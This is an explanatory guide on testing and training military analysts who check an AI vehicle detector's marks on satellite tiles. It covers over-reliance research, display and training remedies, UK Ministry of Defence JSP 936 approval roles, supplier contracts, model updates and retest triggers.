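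To detect practice, the team needs some tiles that nobody outside it has seen. Analysts talk to each other, so those who take the test on Friday may have heard about the lake from those who took it on Monday. If scores rise from one day to the next on the old tiles but stay level on the new ones, the test has leaked.

Averages can hide the most serious fault. In this invented trial, 24 analysts each see five false marks of each type, for a total of 120 per type.

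| What the detector marked by mistake | Caught, out of 120 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesters | 114 | 95% |
| Farm buildings | 112 | 93% |
| Shadows | 110 | 92% |
| Bare tracks left by a vehicle that has gone | 48 | 40% |
| All types | 384 out of 480 | 80% |

The overall figure of 80% matches a pass mark of 16 out of 20, but the analysts accept most of the false marks on bare tracks, perhaps because they think the detector looks only for the hull. An enemy could therefore fill the report with false detections by driving a few vehicles back and forth across a field. An individual analyst with the same weakness can still pass by catching all 15 errors of the other types and only one of the five on tracks.

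The team can prevent this by adding a minimum for each type of error, such as catching three out of five. An analyst who catches 20% of the errors on tracks would reach that minimum only about 6% of the time. An analyst who catches 90% of every type would fall short on at least one of the four about 3% of the time, so the extra rule would fail few good analysts. The team has to choose the types in advance, from its list of the detector's known weaknesses, because if it sorts the errors into enough groups afterwards, it will find one with a low score by chance.

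Scores alone can't prove that someone moved the pass mark, but an odd mark, such as 17 out of 23, is a reason to ask whether the team dropped any tiles. If it dropped them for a good reason, such as a mistake in the answer key, it should publish the results with and without them. If the original mark turns out to have been foolish, the team can set a better one, but must test it on a new group of analysts.

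## Correcting a failed test through displays, explanations and training

Another course helps analysts who fail a test only if they lacked something a course can teach. An analyst who had no time to look at each mark needs fewer marks to check or more colleagues to share the work, and one who had no authority to leave a mark out needs a rule that allows it. Most of the remaining failures are of four kinds.

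| Failure | What the tests showed | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the output | The analyst says that 95% of the detector's marks are right | Show the chance that a mark is right |
| Not knowing a weakness | The analyst catches most false marks on harvesters but few on bare tracks | Practice on that kind of error |
| Not noticing changed conditions | The analyst carries on using the marks after snow has fallen | A warning, or software that hides the marks |
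| Relying on the detector despite knowing better | The analyst answers the written question about harvesters correctly, then reports a harvester as the vehicle | Ask for the analyst's own judgement before showing the mark |

The wrong remedy wastes time. If an analyst listed snow as one of the detector's weaknesses in the written test but still used its marks in a snowstorm, another lecture on snow would only repeat what they already know.

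If a new display and a new course would both work, the display is usually better because it also helps people who join the unit next year. But it may take months to build, and until then the analysts who failed need a supervisor.

### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report, offer a way to decide what an operator should see. Their model is for agents, programs that pursue a goal with some independence. It has three levels, based on Endsley's three parts of situation awareness:

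- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is why: the reasoning behind the action and the constraints the agent took into account.
- Level 3 is what the agent expects: the likely result, the chance of success and the uncertainty in these predictions.

For software that decides where a drone flies next, level 1 might be "Going to field 12", level 2 "Cloud over field 9; no image of field 12 since yesterday", and level 3 "Arrival in six minutes; 70% chance of a clear image".

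In Endsley's theory, each level depends on the one before it. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, so an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected result. They also don't expect more information to increase trust, because an operator who learns from the screen that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a main plan and a second choice. Each person did eight missions with only the basic plan on the screen, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with its predictions and uncertainty added as well. In three of every eight missions, the main plan was wrong because of outside information,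 such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, reports that people accepted 87% of correct recommendations when the screen showed the reasoning, an improvement of 11% on showing the basic plan. Adding predictions and uncertainty brought this to 89%, which was not a reliable difference. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports that people were also better at rejecting wrong recommendations when the screen showed everything. They took no longer to decide, and their workload did not rise.

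The participants were college students. They had to choose one of the two plans, as Chan (2017) points out in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, but a real operator might reject both.

The type of error probably matters more. The agent's plans went wrong because they didn't account for facts that the participants received separately, so the participants could see from its reasoning what it had missed. The vehicle detector's errors mostly come from what it learned in training, and operators won't receive a message from headquarters that reveals them. The experiment therefore supports showing operators the reasoning of planning software more strongly than it supports putting heat maps over the detector's marks.

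Displaying more information can also slow people's decisions or make them less critical. In a repeat of the experiment with a different screen, people again did best with everything displayed but took longer to decide. In another study, an agent called RoboLeader recommended changes to a convoy's route. When people knew little about the alternative route, seeing the reason for a recommendation ("dense fog") made them less likely to accept it uncritically. But when the screen also showed the age of the fog report ("1 hour"), they were about as likely to do so as people who saw no reason.

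The researchers suspected that the age was hard to interpret, since fog may or may not clear in an hour. The analyst's screen should therefore show what an image's age means as well as the age itself, for example "Image 26 hours old: do not report as current". The team should also test each addition to the screen separately, so that it can remove any that do harm.

### Showing the chance that a mark is right

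An analyst who thinks that 95% of marks are right needs to see something like "About one in three of today's marks are right". To calculate that figure, the software needs the detector's two error rates in today's conditions and the share of tiles that contain the vehicle. The developers have measured the error rates over farmland. Nobody knows that share in advance, and the unit is searching partly to find it out.

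The software could estimate the share from the number of marks. If *m* is the share of all tiles that the detector marks, *s* the share of vehicles it finds and *f* the share of other tiles it wrongly marks, then the share of tiles with the vehicle is

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With 293 marks on 10,000 tiles, this gives (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or 1%, which is correct. But the formula assumes that *f* is still 2%. On the day harvesters push the number of marks to 1,130, the screen would put the share of correct marks at 84%, when the true share is 8%.

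It is safer to check some marks. The software picks 30 of the day's marks at random, and an experienced analyst examines them carefully, using radar or a second image where possible. At 20 seconds each, this takes ten minutes. If ten are right, the screen can say:

*About a third of today's marks are right (10 of 30 checked; probably between 17% and 53%).*

On the harvester day, only two or three of the 30 would probably be right, which nobody could mistake for 84%.

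The sample also provides the missing share. A third of 293 marks is about 98 vehicles, and if the detector finds 95% of them, about 103 of the 10,000 tiles contain one. The software can then correct the score of an individual mark:

corrected odds = odds from the score × today's odds ÷ odds in the images used to check the scores

If the developers checked a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) where one tile in ten held the vehicle, that score is too high where only one in a hundred does. The corrected odds are 9 × (1/99) ÷ (1/9), or 0.82 to 1, so the screen should show 45% instead of 0.9.

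Over snow, a sample would still show how many marks are right, but not how many vehicles the detector misses. The screen should show that nobody has measured the misses over snow, and should not display the farmland figure. The commander may need a different display, such as "roughly 100 vehicles, most not yet confirmed". The Ministry of Defence suggests different views for people with different needs (JSP 936, paragraph 167).

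### Warnings about changed conditions

In paragraph 179, the Ministry of Defence requires monitoring of the environment to make sure that a system stays within its operating conditions, but it does not say that the operator has to do this. Software can read the camera's model number from the image file, and a simple check for large white areas would catch most snow. The software can then display a warning or hide the marks. Hiding them is safer if analysts have been shown to miss or ignore warnings, but the unit then loses a usable batch when there is a false alarm.

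A warning light can also lead analysts to stop checking the fields for snow themselves. Chen and colleagues describe two ways of depending on an alert: acting when it appears, and taking no precautions when it doesn't. The retest should therefore include some unsuitable batches that the software doesn't recognise, such as images of a flooded valley. If analysts stop nearly all the batches with a warning and hardly any of the unsuitable ones without, they understand the warning light better than they understand the detector's limits.

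### Explanations that are quicker to check than the task

When analysts know about a weakness but still accept false marks, adding an explanation beside each mark may not make them more careful. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on three datasets, with an AI about as accurate as the people it helped. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

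*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that this depends on effort. When the researchers made the task harder, people used the explanations and relied less on wrong advice than people who saw only the AI's predictions. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied more. Offering a bonus for good answers also reduced over-reliance. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is at least partly a strategic choice, because people decide whether checking is worth the effort.

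Heat maps on the analyst's screen are therefore unlikely to help, even if they accurately reflect the model. The analyst can look at a tile in about five seconds, and interpreting a heat map is unlikely to be quicker. Explanations are more likely to help with the language model that drafts lines for the commander. Suppose it works from twenty reports, which take an hour to read. If the draft links each claim to the sentence that supports it, the analyst can check the claims in five minutes. This would catch a claim that the reports don't support, but not a report that the draft left out, so someone still has to look through the uncited reports from time to time.

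The result with the bonus also applies to units. If the supervisor praises the analyst who clears the most marks in an hour, checking slows that analyst down and brings them no benefit. The supervisor could instead count the false marks each analyst catches, which would cost less than a new screen.

### Comparing the analyst, the detector and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary). The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

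For the analyst and the detector, the average result might look like this:

| Who decides | Right, out of 100 tiles |
|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 70 |
| Detector alone | 80 |
| Analyst with the detector | 76 |

The detector has helped the analyst, but the analyst has overruled it too often or at the wrong times. This result would count as a success in a trial that compared only the first and last rows.

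Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI in 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is less certain. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only about 30 papers at each stage.

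In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. This need not contradict Bansal and colleagues. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and explanations make people accept 10 more of its outputs, regardless of whether they are right. If nine of those are correct and one is wrong, people's average score improves even though they catch fewer of the system's errors. A military team that cares most about accepted errors should therefore check how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, as well as the average score.

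Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They warn that such comparisons don't prove cause and effect, because the experiments differed in other ways. Still, dividing the task would take little effort to try. Analysts could search the tree lines and leave the open fields to the detector, whose unchecked marks would go to the commander labelled as unconfirmed.

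### Asking for the analyst's judgement first

Another remedy for over-reliance is to make the analyst commit to an answer before seeing the detector's. Researchers call such features cognitive forcing functions because they make people think analytically about advice they might otherwise accept. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), these features reduced over-reliance significantly more than simply showing people explanations.

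People performed better with designs they liked less and trusted less, so a team that chose its screen by satisfaction survey would probably remove the feature. The benefit was greatest for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy thinking hard, so the team should look at each analyst's results after the change.

Asking for a first answer also adds time. If each answer takes five seconds, the 293 marks add 24 minutes to a job that has to be finished in 40. Doing it for all 10,000 tiles would mean searching them by eye, and the unit would no longer need the detector. A sensible compromise is to require a first answer only where a mistake would do serious harm. For example, requiring one for the 30 marks nearest the convoy's route would add two and a half minutes.

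Hiding the mark isn't enough if the analyst knows that the software shows only marked tiles. The team can mix in some unmarked tiles, ideally from the tree lines, where the analyst might also find a vehicle that the detector missed. A hundred extra tiles at eight seconds each take about 13 minutes.

Analysts who have already answered may also stick with their first answer, as people did in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment. If the analysts now catch more false marks but also drop more real vehicles from the report, the team has to decide whether the gain outweighs the loss.

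### Practice on the detector's real errors

The Ministry of Defence offers some basic AI training through the Defence Learning Environment, its online learning system, and wants staff to take it alongside training for their particular role. The Defence AI Centre is responsible for coordinating the training requirements for the AI-specific roles in JSP 936. A general course can teach staff that trained models make mistakes, but only the project team knows that this detector performs poorly on bare tracks, so the team has to provide that part of the training itself.

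Training could teach analysts how the model works or let them practise on its mistakes. A lesson on how the model works is quick to prepare and may help in situations that nobody has tested, such as a vehicle on concrete. But this knowledge does not necessarily help people catch the model's errors, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found when people used a model to estimate the prices of New York flats.

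Practice teaches analysts to recognise the patterns themselves. Chen and colleagues cite chess research in which experts remembered different patterns and search strategies from novices, and they attribute such knowledge to practice and experience.

Analysts can't get this practice on shift, because they rarely learn whether they were right. A patrol may report that a supposed vehicle was a barn, but only hours later, after the analyst has gone home. If nobody finds a missed vehicle, the analyst never hears about it. An analyst could work shifts for ten years and end up confident but no better at recognising bare tracks.

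A practice session on bare tracks might go like this:

1. The team selects 20 false marks on bare tracks from the detector's records, and 20 correct marks on vehicles standing at the end of tracks.
2. The analyst sees one tile at a time, with its mark, and has eight seconds to accept or reject it.
3. The screen immediately shows the right answer and the part of the image that settles it, such as a hull or an empty patch of grass.
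4. After all 40 tiles, which take about 20 minutes, the analyst describes what distinguished the two groups.
5. The next day, the analyst judges new tiles without feedback, mixed with ordinary marks in realistic proportions.

Without the correct marks, the analyst would learn to reject anything with tracks. The last step is needed because an analyst who does well with feedback after every tile may do worse without it, and because half the tiles in the first session had false marks on tracks, far more than on a normal day.

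A short explanation probably works best during the session, right after the analyst makes the mistake. "The detector may respond to the tracks themselves" means more to someone who has just reported an empty field. A team with enough analysts could test this by giving half of them a lesson and the other half an equally long practice session, then testing both groups on familiar errors and on conditions that neither has seen. I expect the practice group to do better on the familiar errors, and perhaps the lesson group to do better on the new conditions.

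In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence calls for practice in going back to manual work. Each exercise should start while the detector still works. It could begin with a light haze that slowly thickens, so that the analyst has to decide when to stop relying on the detector's marks. An analyst who stops as soon as haze appears loses the help of a detector that is still working. These sessions also maintain analysts' ability to search by eye, since, as Bhaskara notes, operators can lose skills when they supervise autonomous systems.

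### Narrowing or withdrawing the system

Training cannot correct some failures. The detector's errors may follow no pattern that a person can learn, or the image may not show that the detector is wrong. An analyst may recognise bare tracks in a minute but not in eight seconds. A unit may also lose its analysts every six months, before many of them have reached the standard. In these cases, the team should change what people are allowed to do with the detector.

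In paragraph 75, the Ministry of Defence requires measures that constrain a system's behaviour, and says that the limits may concern place, time or function. For the detector, they might be:

| Limit | Example | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Place | No marks over a tank training area, where bare tracks are everywhere | Someone has to search that area by eye |
| Time | No marks during the harvest | The unit loses the detector for several weeks |
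| Function | Marks may show analysts where to look, but a report needs radar or a second image | Reports take longer, and some vehicles go unreported |

If the tank training area covers 1,500 tiles, searching it by eye takes about two hours. A unit that can't spare the time must report the area as unsearched, which is still better than reporting many vehicles that aren't there.

A limit is useful only if the operator can keep to it. The rule "don't use the detector over snow" won't help analysts who failed the test because they didn't notice the snow. Either the software has to enforce that limit or a supervisor has to approve each batch. For risky decisions, the Ministry of Defence also recommends extra checks by a subject matter expert (paragraph 180). In a unit with one strong analyst and five weak ones, these checks may be the quickest solution, provided they continue when the strong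 analyst is on leave.

Sometimes the limits leave too little for the detector to do. In paragraph 206, the Ministry of Defence forbids the adoption of AI where problems such as excessive complexity or unpredictable behaviour create too much risk. Under paragraph 91, an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until it has been reviewed at the appropriate level. Neither paragraph covers operators who fail a test. But if the safety argument relies on analysts to catch false marks, and they still can't do so after training, the argument no longer holds. The team then has to tell the person who owns the risk.

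Deciding whether to withdraw the detector is easiest when the trial includes a group that works without it. If those analysts find as many vehicles in the time available and report fewer false ones, the unit should search by eye until the developers have improved the detector. If they find far fewer, the risk owner has to weigh the vehicles that analysts would miss without the detector against the false reports that nobody can yet prevent.

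## Who accepts the evidence, and when to test again

Even if 22 of 24 analysts pass the trial, someone must decide whether that is good enough to put the detector into service. Paragraph 6 of the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 gives this job to the risk owners. They must judge whether the evidence justifies the confidence people place in the system, and keep doing so throughout its life.

Risk owners need something shorter than a trial's raw results. In its 2025 report on the RAISOs, the Ministry of Defence describes assurance as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument. For the vehicle detector, the argument could fit on two pages:

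| Part | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least three-quarters of analysts who finish the two-day course can use version 3 of the detector over farmland in daylight to the required standard |
| Requirement | The four requirements, their pass marks, and the date on which the team fixed them |
| Trial result | 22 of 24 analysts passed, so with 95% confidence at least 76% of such analysts would pass |
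| Known misconceptions | Analysts caught only 40% of false marks on bare tracks in the first trial, and 85% in the second, after extra practice |
| Limits of use | No marks over the tank training area; nobody works alone before passing the individual test |

The claim in the table names the version, the conditions and the training. It is useful because a result could contradict it, unlike a claim such as "analysts understand the detector". If the team leaves out the misconceptions because it has corrected most of them, a risk owner who has never heard about the bare tracks might well lift the ban on using the detector over the tank training area.

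### Who has to approve it

The file goes first to the senior responsible owner (SRO), who is accountable for the whole project. If an AI project is medium or high risk, the SRO must tell the organisation's RAISO (paragraph 104). JSP 936 rates ethical risk as minor, moderate, major, severe or critical, so it's not obvious what "medium" covers. An SRO who is unsure should tell the RAISO.

According to the Ministry of Defence's 2025 report, RAISOs make sure that their organisation has suitable processes and a way to pass serious risks upwards. They are not responsible for assuring individual systems, so the RAISO does not certify the detector. Before the trial, the team should ask the RAISO who in the organisation will accept evidence about operators.

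The level of approval depends on the ethical risk. The organisation that runs the project, such as the Army, oversees minor and moderate risks. Major risks need ministry-level oversight, for example by the Investments Approvals Committee. Decisions on the highest risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. Attacks that use AI get special attention, as do "novel and contentious" applications.

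The rating covers residual risk, the risk that remains when the controls work as intended (paragraph 88). The analyst is one of those controls. Suppose the team initially rated the detector "moderate" because it assumed analysts would reject 90% of false marks. If they reject only 60% in the trial, the right rating may be "major", which would move the decision to a more senior body. The Ministry of Defence requires a new assessment when material changes to a project's scope or outputs affect its risk (paragraph 86). It does not mention trial results, but a team can hardly justify keeping a rating based on an assumption that the trial disproved.

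When the detector moves from the organisation that developed it to the one that will use it, the new RAISO must understand and accept the risk (paragraph 102). The file on operators should move with the detector, because the new organisation's analysts may have different experience.

### The annual statement

Every year, the board of each major organisation must give the Second Permanent Under Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The detector might get one line of the statement. The statement would be more useful if it also gave the number of the organisation's AI systems that have a current operator trial and the number that rely on attendance lists.

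The Ministry of Defence's public summary of the first statements contains no such count. It lists 17 organisations with a RAISO, and its only figure on training is that over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The rest of its account of progress has no numbers:

- On training, a programme called Digital Skills for Defence serves leaders, specialists and the wider workforce, and most statements said that the wider workforce still had to reach a basic level of competence.
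- On skills, the ministry is setting up teams of qualified specialists, some of them with contractors, to ease the shortage of such people.
- On assurance, some organisations had adapted the central framework to their own work, while a minority said they were not yet exploiting AI.

None of this shows whether an organisation's analysts can spot a harvester. There was no public sign of a second report by early December 2026.

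### Model cards and system cards

The *AI Practitioner's Handbook* covers the paperwork in more detail. According to Whittaker, it sets out the recommended activities, the evidence they require and the escalation routes between development teams, SROs, RAISOs and their organisations. It has resources for starting a project, gathering evidence, testing, deploying and monitoring, and it treats assurance as a cycle in which teams keep reviewing risks and benefits.

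The operator results belong in the handbook's system card, which is meant to be the "single source of truth" about the risks and environment of the whole system. Whether analysts catch false marks depends on the screen, the course and the eight seconds they have for each mark, as well as on the model. A neighbouring unit that uses the same model with a different screen can therefore reuse the model card but not the trial result.

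The model card should list the detector's known types of error, each with a reference to the test result showing how well operators catch it. A developer who adds "covered trailers" to the list will then see that nobody has tested whether analysts catch the detector's errors on them.

The cards do not specify how much evidence is enough. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a Washington think-tank brief, recommends that the Defence AI Centre publish minimum assurance thresholds for each level of risk. Until the Centre does, the team has to agree a threshold with the risk owner.

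### Systems from suppliers and allies

Many teams will buy a detector and never see the model inside it. Under paragraph 198 of JSP 936, bought AI needs the same level of confidence as AI the ministry develops itself. Contracts must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence (paragraph 200), but only "should" consider access to data, algorithms and models through the system's life (paragraph 203). CSIS adds that the ministry's standard conditions suit patents, designs and technical documents better than training data or model weights.

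The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* provides a system card for bought AI, but warns that suppliers may be reluctant to share all the relevant information. Most of the operator tests can be run without that information because they need only the detector's outputs.

| Test | What the team needs | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating what share of marks are right | Error rates in the unit's own conditions | Measure them on tiles whose contents the team knows |
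| Prediction and reliance tests | Recorded outputs, including real errors | Collect them in normal use |
| Painting out the tracks and running the detector again | Permission to run it on edited images | Photograph vehicles on grass and on concrete |
| Checking that the test tiles were not in the training data | A list of the training images | Use images taken after delivery |
| Scrambling the network to check a heat map | The model's weights | Leave the heat map off the screen |

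At a false-mark rate of 2%, the team has to run about 2,000 empty tiles to collect 40 false marks. Collecting 20 missed vehicles takes about 400 tiles that contain a vehicle, and those tiles will probably be harder to find.

If an ally shares the detector's marks but not the detector, the team can save the marks, wait until it knows which were right, and build a reliance test from them. The team can't choose the conditions, so it may have to wait a long time for some of them, such as snow.

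Where the UK uses AI from abroad, the RAISO must be satisfied that it meets UK policy, which includes providing a statement of AI ethics assurance (paragraph 113). An ally's approval is weak evidence about British analysts, who took a different course and may use the marks for something else. The ally may also have too few staff to carry out its checks. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, October 2026) reported that the US office overseeing responsible military AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. These figures don't show that any particular American system is unsafe, but they are a good reason to ask for the test results as well as the certificate. The UK announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States in September, according to War on the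 Rocks, so the question may come up more often.

Advance notice of updates may be the most valuable contract term for operators. The team should also ask for a list of the errors each update introduces, and for the right to go back to the old version. It can also run the same 500 tiles through the detector every month; if the marks change, somebody has probably changed the software.

### Fitting tests into three months

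Since April 2026, the ministry has had a three-month fast lane for buying software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment. Before that, according to CSIS, it took 6.5 years on average to award a contract above £20 million. That average runs to the contract award, so the three months probably also end when the contract is signed, before the analyst first uses the detector on shift.

A full trial is unlikely to fit into those 13 weeks, particularly if it counts as research, because the ethics review alone takes around two months. But the team can write the requirements, run several suppliers' detectors on the same tiles, and try each one on six analysts for an afternoon. Six people are too few to establish a pass rate, though they may reveal a large difference between products:

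| Detector | False marks in a day | Share that analysts catch | False vehicles reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 60% | 60 |
| B | 200 | 90% | 20 |

If the detectors are otherwise equal, a comparison of the models alone would favour A, but the unit would be better off with B.

The Defence AI Centre's AI Model Arena could supply the second column. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, it is a pilot platform where suppliers demonstrate their models against defence use cases. The unit's own analysts have to supply the third column.

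The full trial then takes place after the contract is signed, so the contract should make entry into service, and preferably a payment, depend on meeting the acceptance criteria. Otherwise the ministry may pay for a detector that its analysts can't use safely.

Some projects may move even faster. The taskforce set up in June 2026 to get AI to the front line has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. Processing intelligence data is among its first tasks, so it could well want a system like the vehicle detector. A team working for the taskforce should ask for written confirmation of which parts of JSP 936 still apply.

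### A better detector and a worse report

A pass applies to the version of the detector that the analysts used. Suppose the developers retrain it. The new version finds 97% of the vehicles instead of 95%, and wrongly marks 1% of the empty tiles instead of 2%. It has stopped marking most harvesters but has begun to mark covered trailers, which the old version never did. The analysts learned from the old version that a mark on anything other than a harvester, a building or a shadow is usually right, so they accept most of the marked trailers as vehicles.

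| What the detector marks by mistake | Share that analysts reject | Old version: marked | Old version: reported | New version: marked | New version: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesters | 95% | 100 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Buildings and shadows | 90% | 98 | 10 | 19 | 2 |
| Covered trailers | 30% | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42 |
| Total | | 198 | 15 | 99 | 45 |

The detector makes half as many false marks, but the commander receives three times as many false reports.

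An update can also improve the detector's total but reduce the number of vehicles the unit finds. The old detector found 79 of 80 vehicles in the open and 16 of 20 beside trees, 95 in all. Analysts searched the tree lines by eye and found three of the four it had missed there, bringing the unit's total to 98. If another update finds all 20 vehicles beside the trees but only 76 in the open, the detector's total rises to 96. But the analysts are still searching the tree lines, where there are no missed vehicles left to find, so the unit's total falls to 96.

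Overall accuracy does not reveal either problem. The developers need to run both versions on the same tiles and list the ones only the old version got right. The Ministry of Defence already requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update (paragraph 172), so most of this information should exist. The team then has to show it to the analysts.

CSIS proposes a quicker approval route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same operating conditions. It would keep the full process for material changes, such as a new design or a new domain. This is sensible for the model, because repeating every test after every update would make frequent updates impossible. But the update that introduced the trailers would probably count as routine. The criteria should also include whether an update creates a type of error that operators have not learned to catch.

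### Retest triggers

A pass can also expire even if the software stays the same. Farmland changes with the seasons, and an enemy may start using decoys. Analysts get out of practice, probably fastest at tasks they seldom do, such as searching by eye after the detector fails. If one of the 24 analysts leaves each month and is replaced by a newcomer, after a year half the unit will be people who were not in the trial.

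JSP 936 requires monitoring and continuing assurance but sets no date for testing operators again. The team can write its own triggers for retesting into the file before the detector enters service.

| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| An update introduces a new type of error | Full trial before the unit uses the new version |
| An update changes the error rates but adds no new type of error | Short check |
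| The developers change the threshold or the screen | Short check; full trial if results fall |
| The unit wants to use the detector in new conditions, such as snow | Developers measure the error rates, then full trial |
| The marks start going to people who select targets | New requirements, new risk rating and full trial |
| A new analyst arrives | The individual test |
| An analyst returns after three months away | Short check for that person |
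| Six months pass without any other trigger | Short check for everyone, including an unannounced detector failure |
| A serious false report or missed vehicle | Find the cause first, then test what it affects |

A short check might take an hour and contain 40 marks, ten of them false. Ten false marks are too few to judge one analyst reliably, so anyone who does badly should take the longer individual test. But a group of 24 gives 240 answers on false marks, which is enough to reveal a large fall in performance since the trial.

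The figures of six months and three months are guesses. The team could retest a third of the analysts after three months, another third after six and the rest after nine, and then choose an interval that ends before the scores drop too far.

Someone must also be responsible for these decisions. CSIS suggests that contracts specify in advance who decides whether to retrain the model and which conditions should prompt them to consider it, including incident reports from operators. It would give routine decisions to the RAISO, although RAISOs currently have a strategic role rather than a technical one. The unit's training officer or a supervisor is probably a better choice for the analysts' retests, because they will know who has been on leave.

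### Learning from use in service

Once the detector is in use, the software can log each mark, its score, whether the analyst opened the tile and what they decided. The unit may be tempted to monitor the override rate (the share of marks that analysts reject) because the log provides it without further work.

A low override rate alone does not show that analysts are rejecting the right marks. Suppose two units review the same 1,000 marks from the detector, 20 of which are false, and each unit rejects 20. The first unit rejects the 20 false marks, while the second rejects 20 marks on real vehicles and includes all 20 false ones in its report. Both units have an override rate of 2%, the same as the share of false marks.

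Telling the units apart requires knowing what was in the tiles. Patrols will check some of the reported vehicles, but not the marks that the analyst rejected. The unit therefore needs to check a random sample of both, using later images, radar or a ground survey.

The detector makes about 2,051 marks a week in the quiet area. Suppose the analysts report 750 of them and reject 1,301, and the unit checks 50 from each group.

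| Analysts' decision | Marks | Right, out of 50 checked | Estimated correct marks | Estimated false marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 750 | 42 | 630 | 120 |
| Rejected | 1,301 | 1 | 26 | 1,275 |

The analysts have accepted about 96% of the correct marks (630 of 656) and rejected about 91% of the false ones (1,275 of 1,395). Their override rate of 63% is about right when only a third of marks are correct, though it might alarm a manager. The count of one vehicle among the rejected marks could easily have been zero or two, so the unit should combine several weeks of results before drawing conclusions.

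Checking for missed vehicles requires a different method. In this area, only about one unmarked tile in 1,900 contains a vehicle, so a sample of 50 would almost certainly contain none. The unit can list vehicles that patrols or other sensors found independently, then check whether the detector marked them and whether the analyst searched those tiles.

The logs also can't show what the analyst would have decided without the mark, so they don't replace a reliance test. If analysts learn that a supervisor worries about low override rates, they may reject a few marks at random, which would raise the override rate but make the reports worse.

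The logs are most useful for showing when to test again. If the share of false marks that analysts reject falls from 91% to 80% over a month, the unit should give the analysts a short test using the types of error the detector made before. If they catch as many of these errors as they used to, the detector or the conditions have probably changed, and the developers should look at the recent images. If they catch fewer, they need more practice or more time for each mark.
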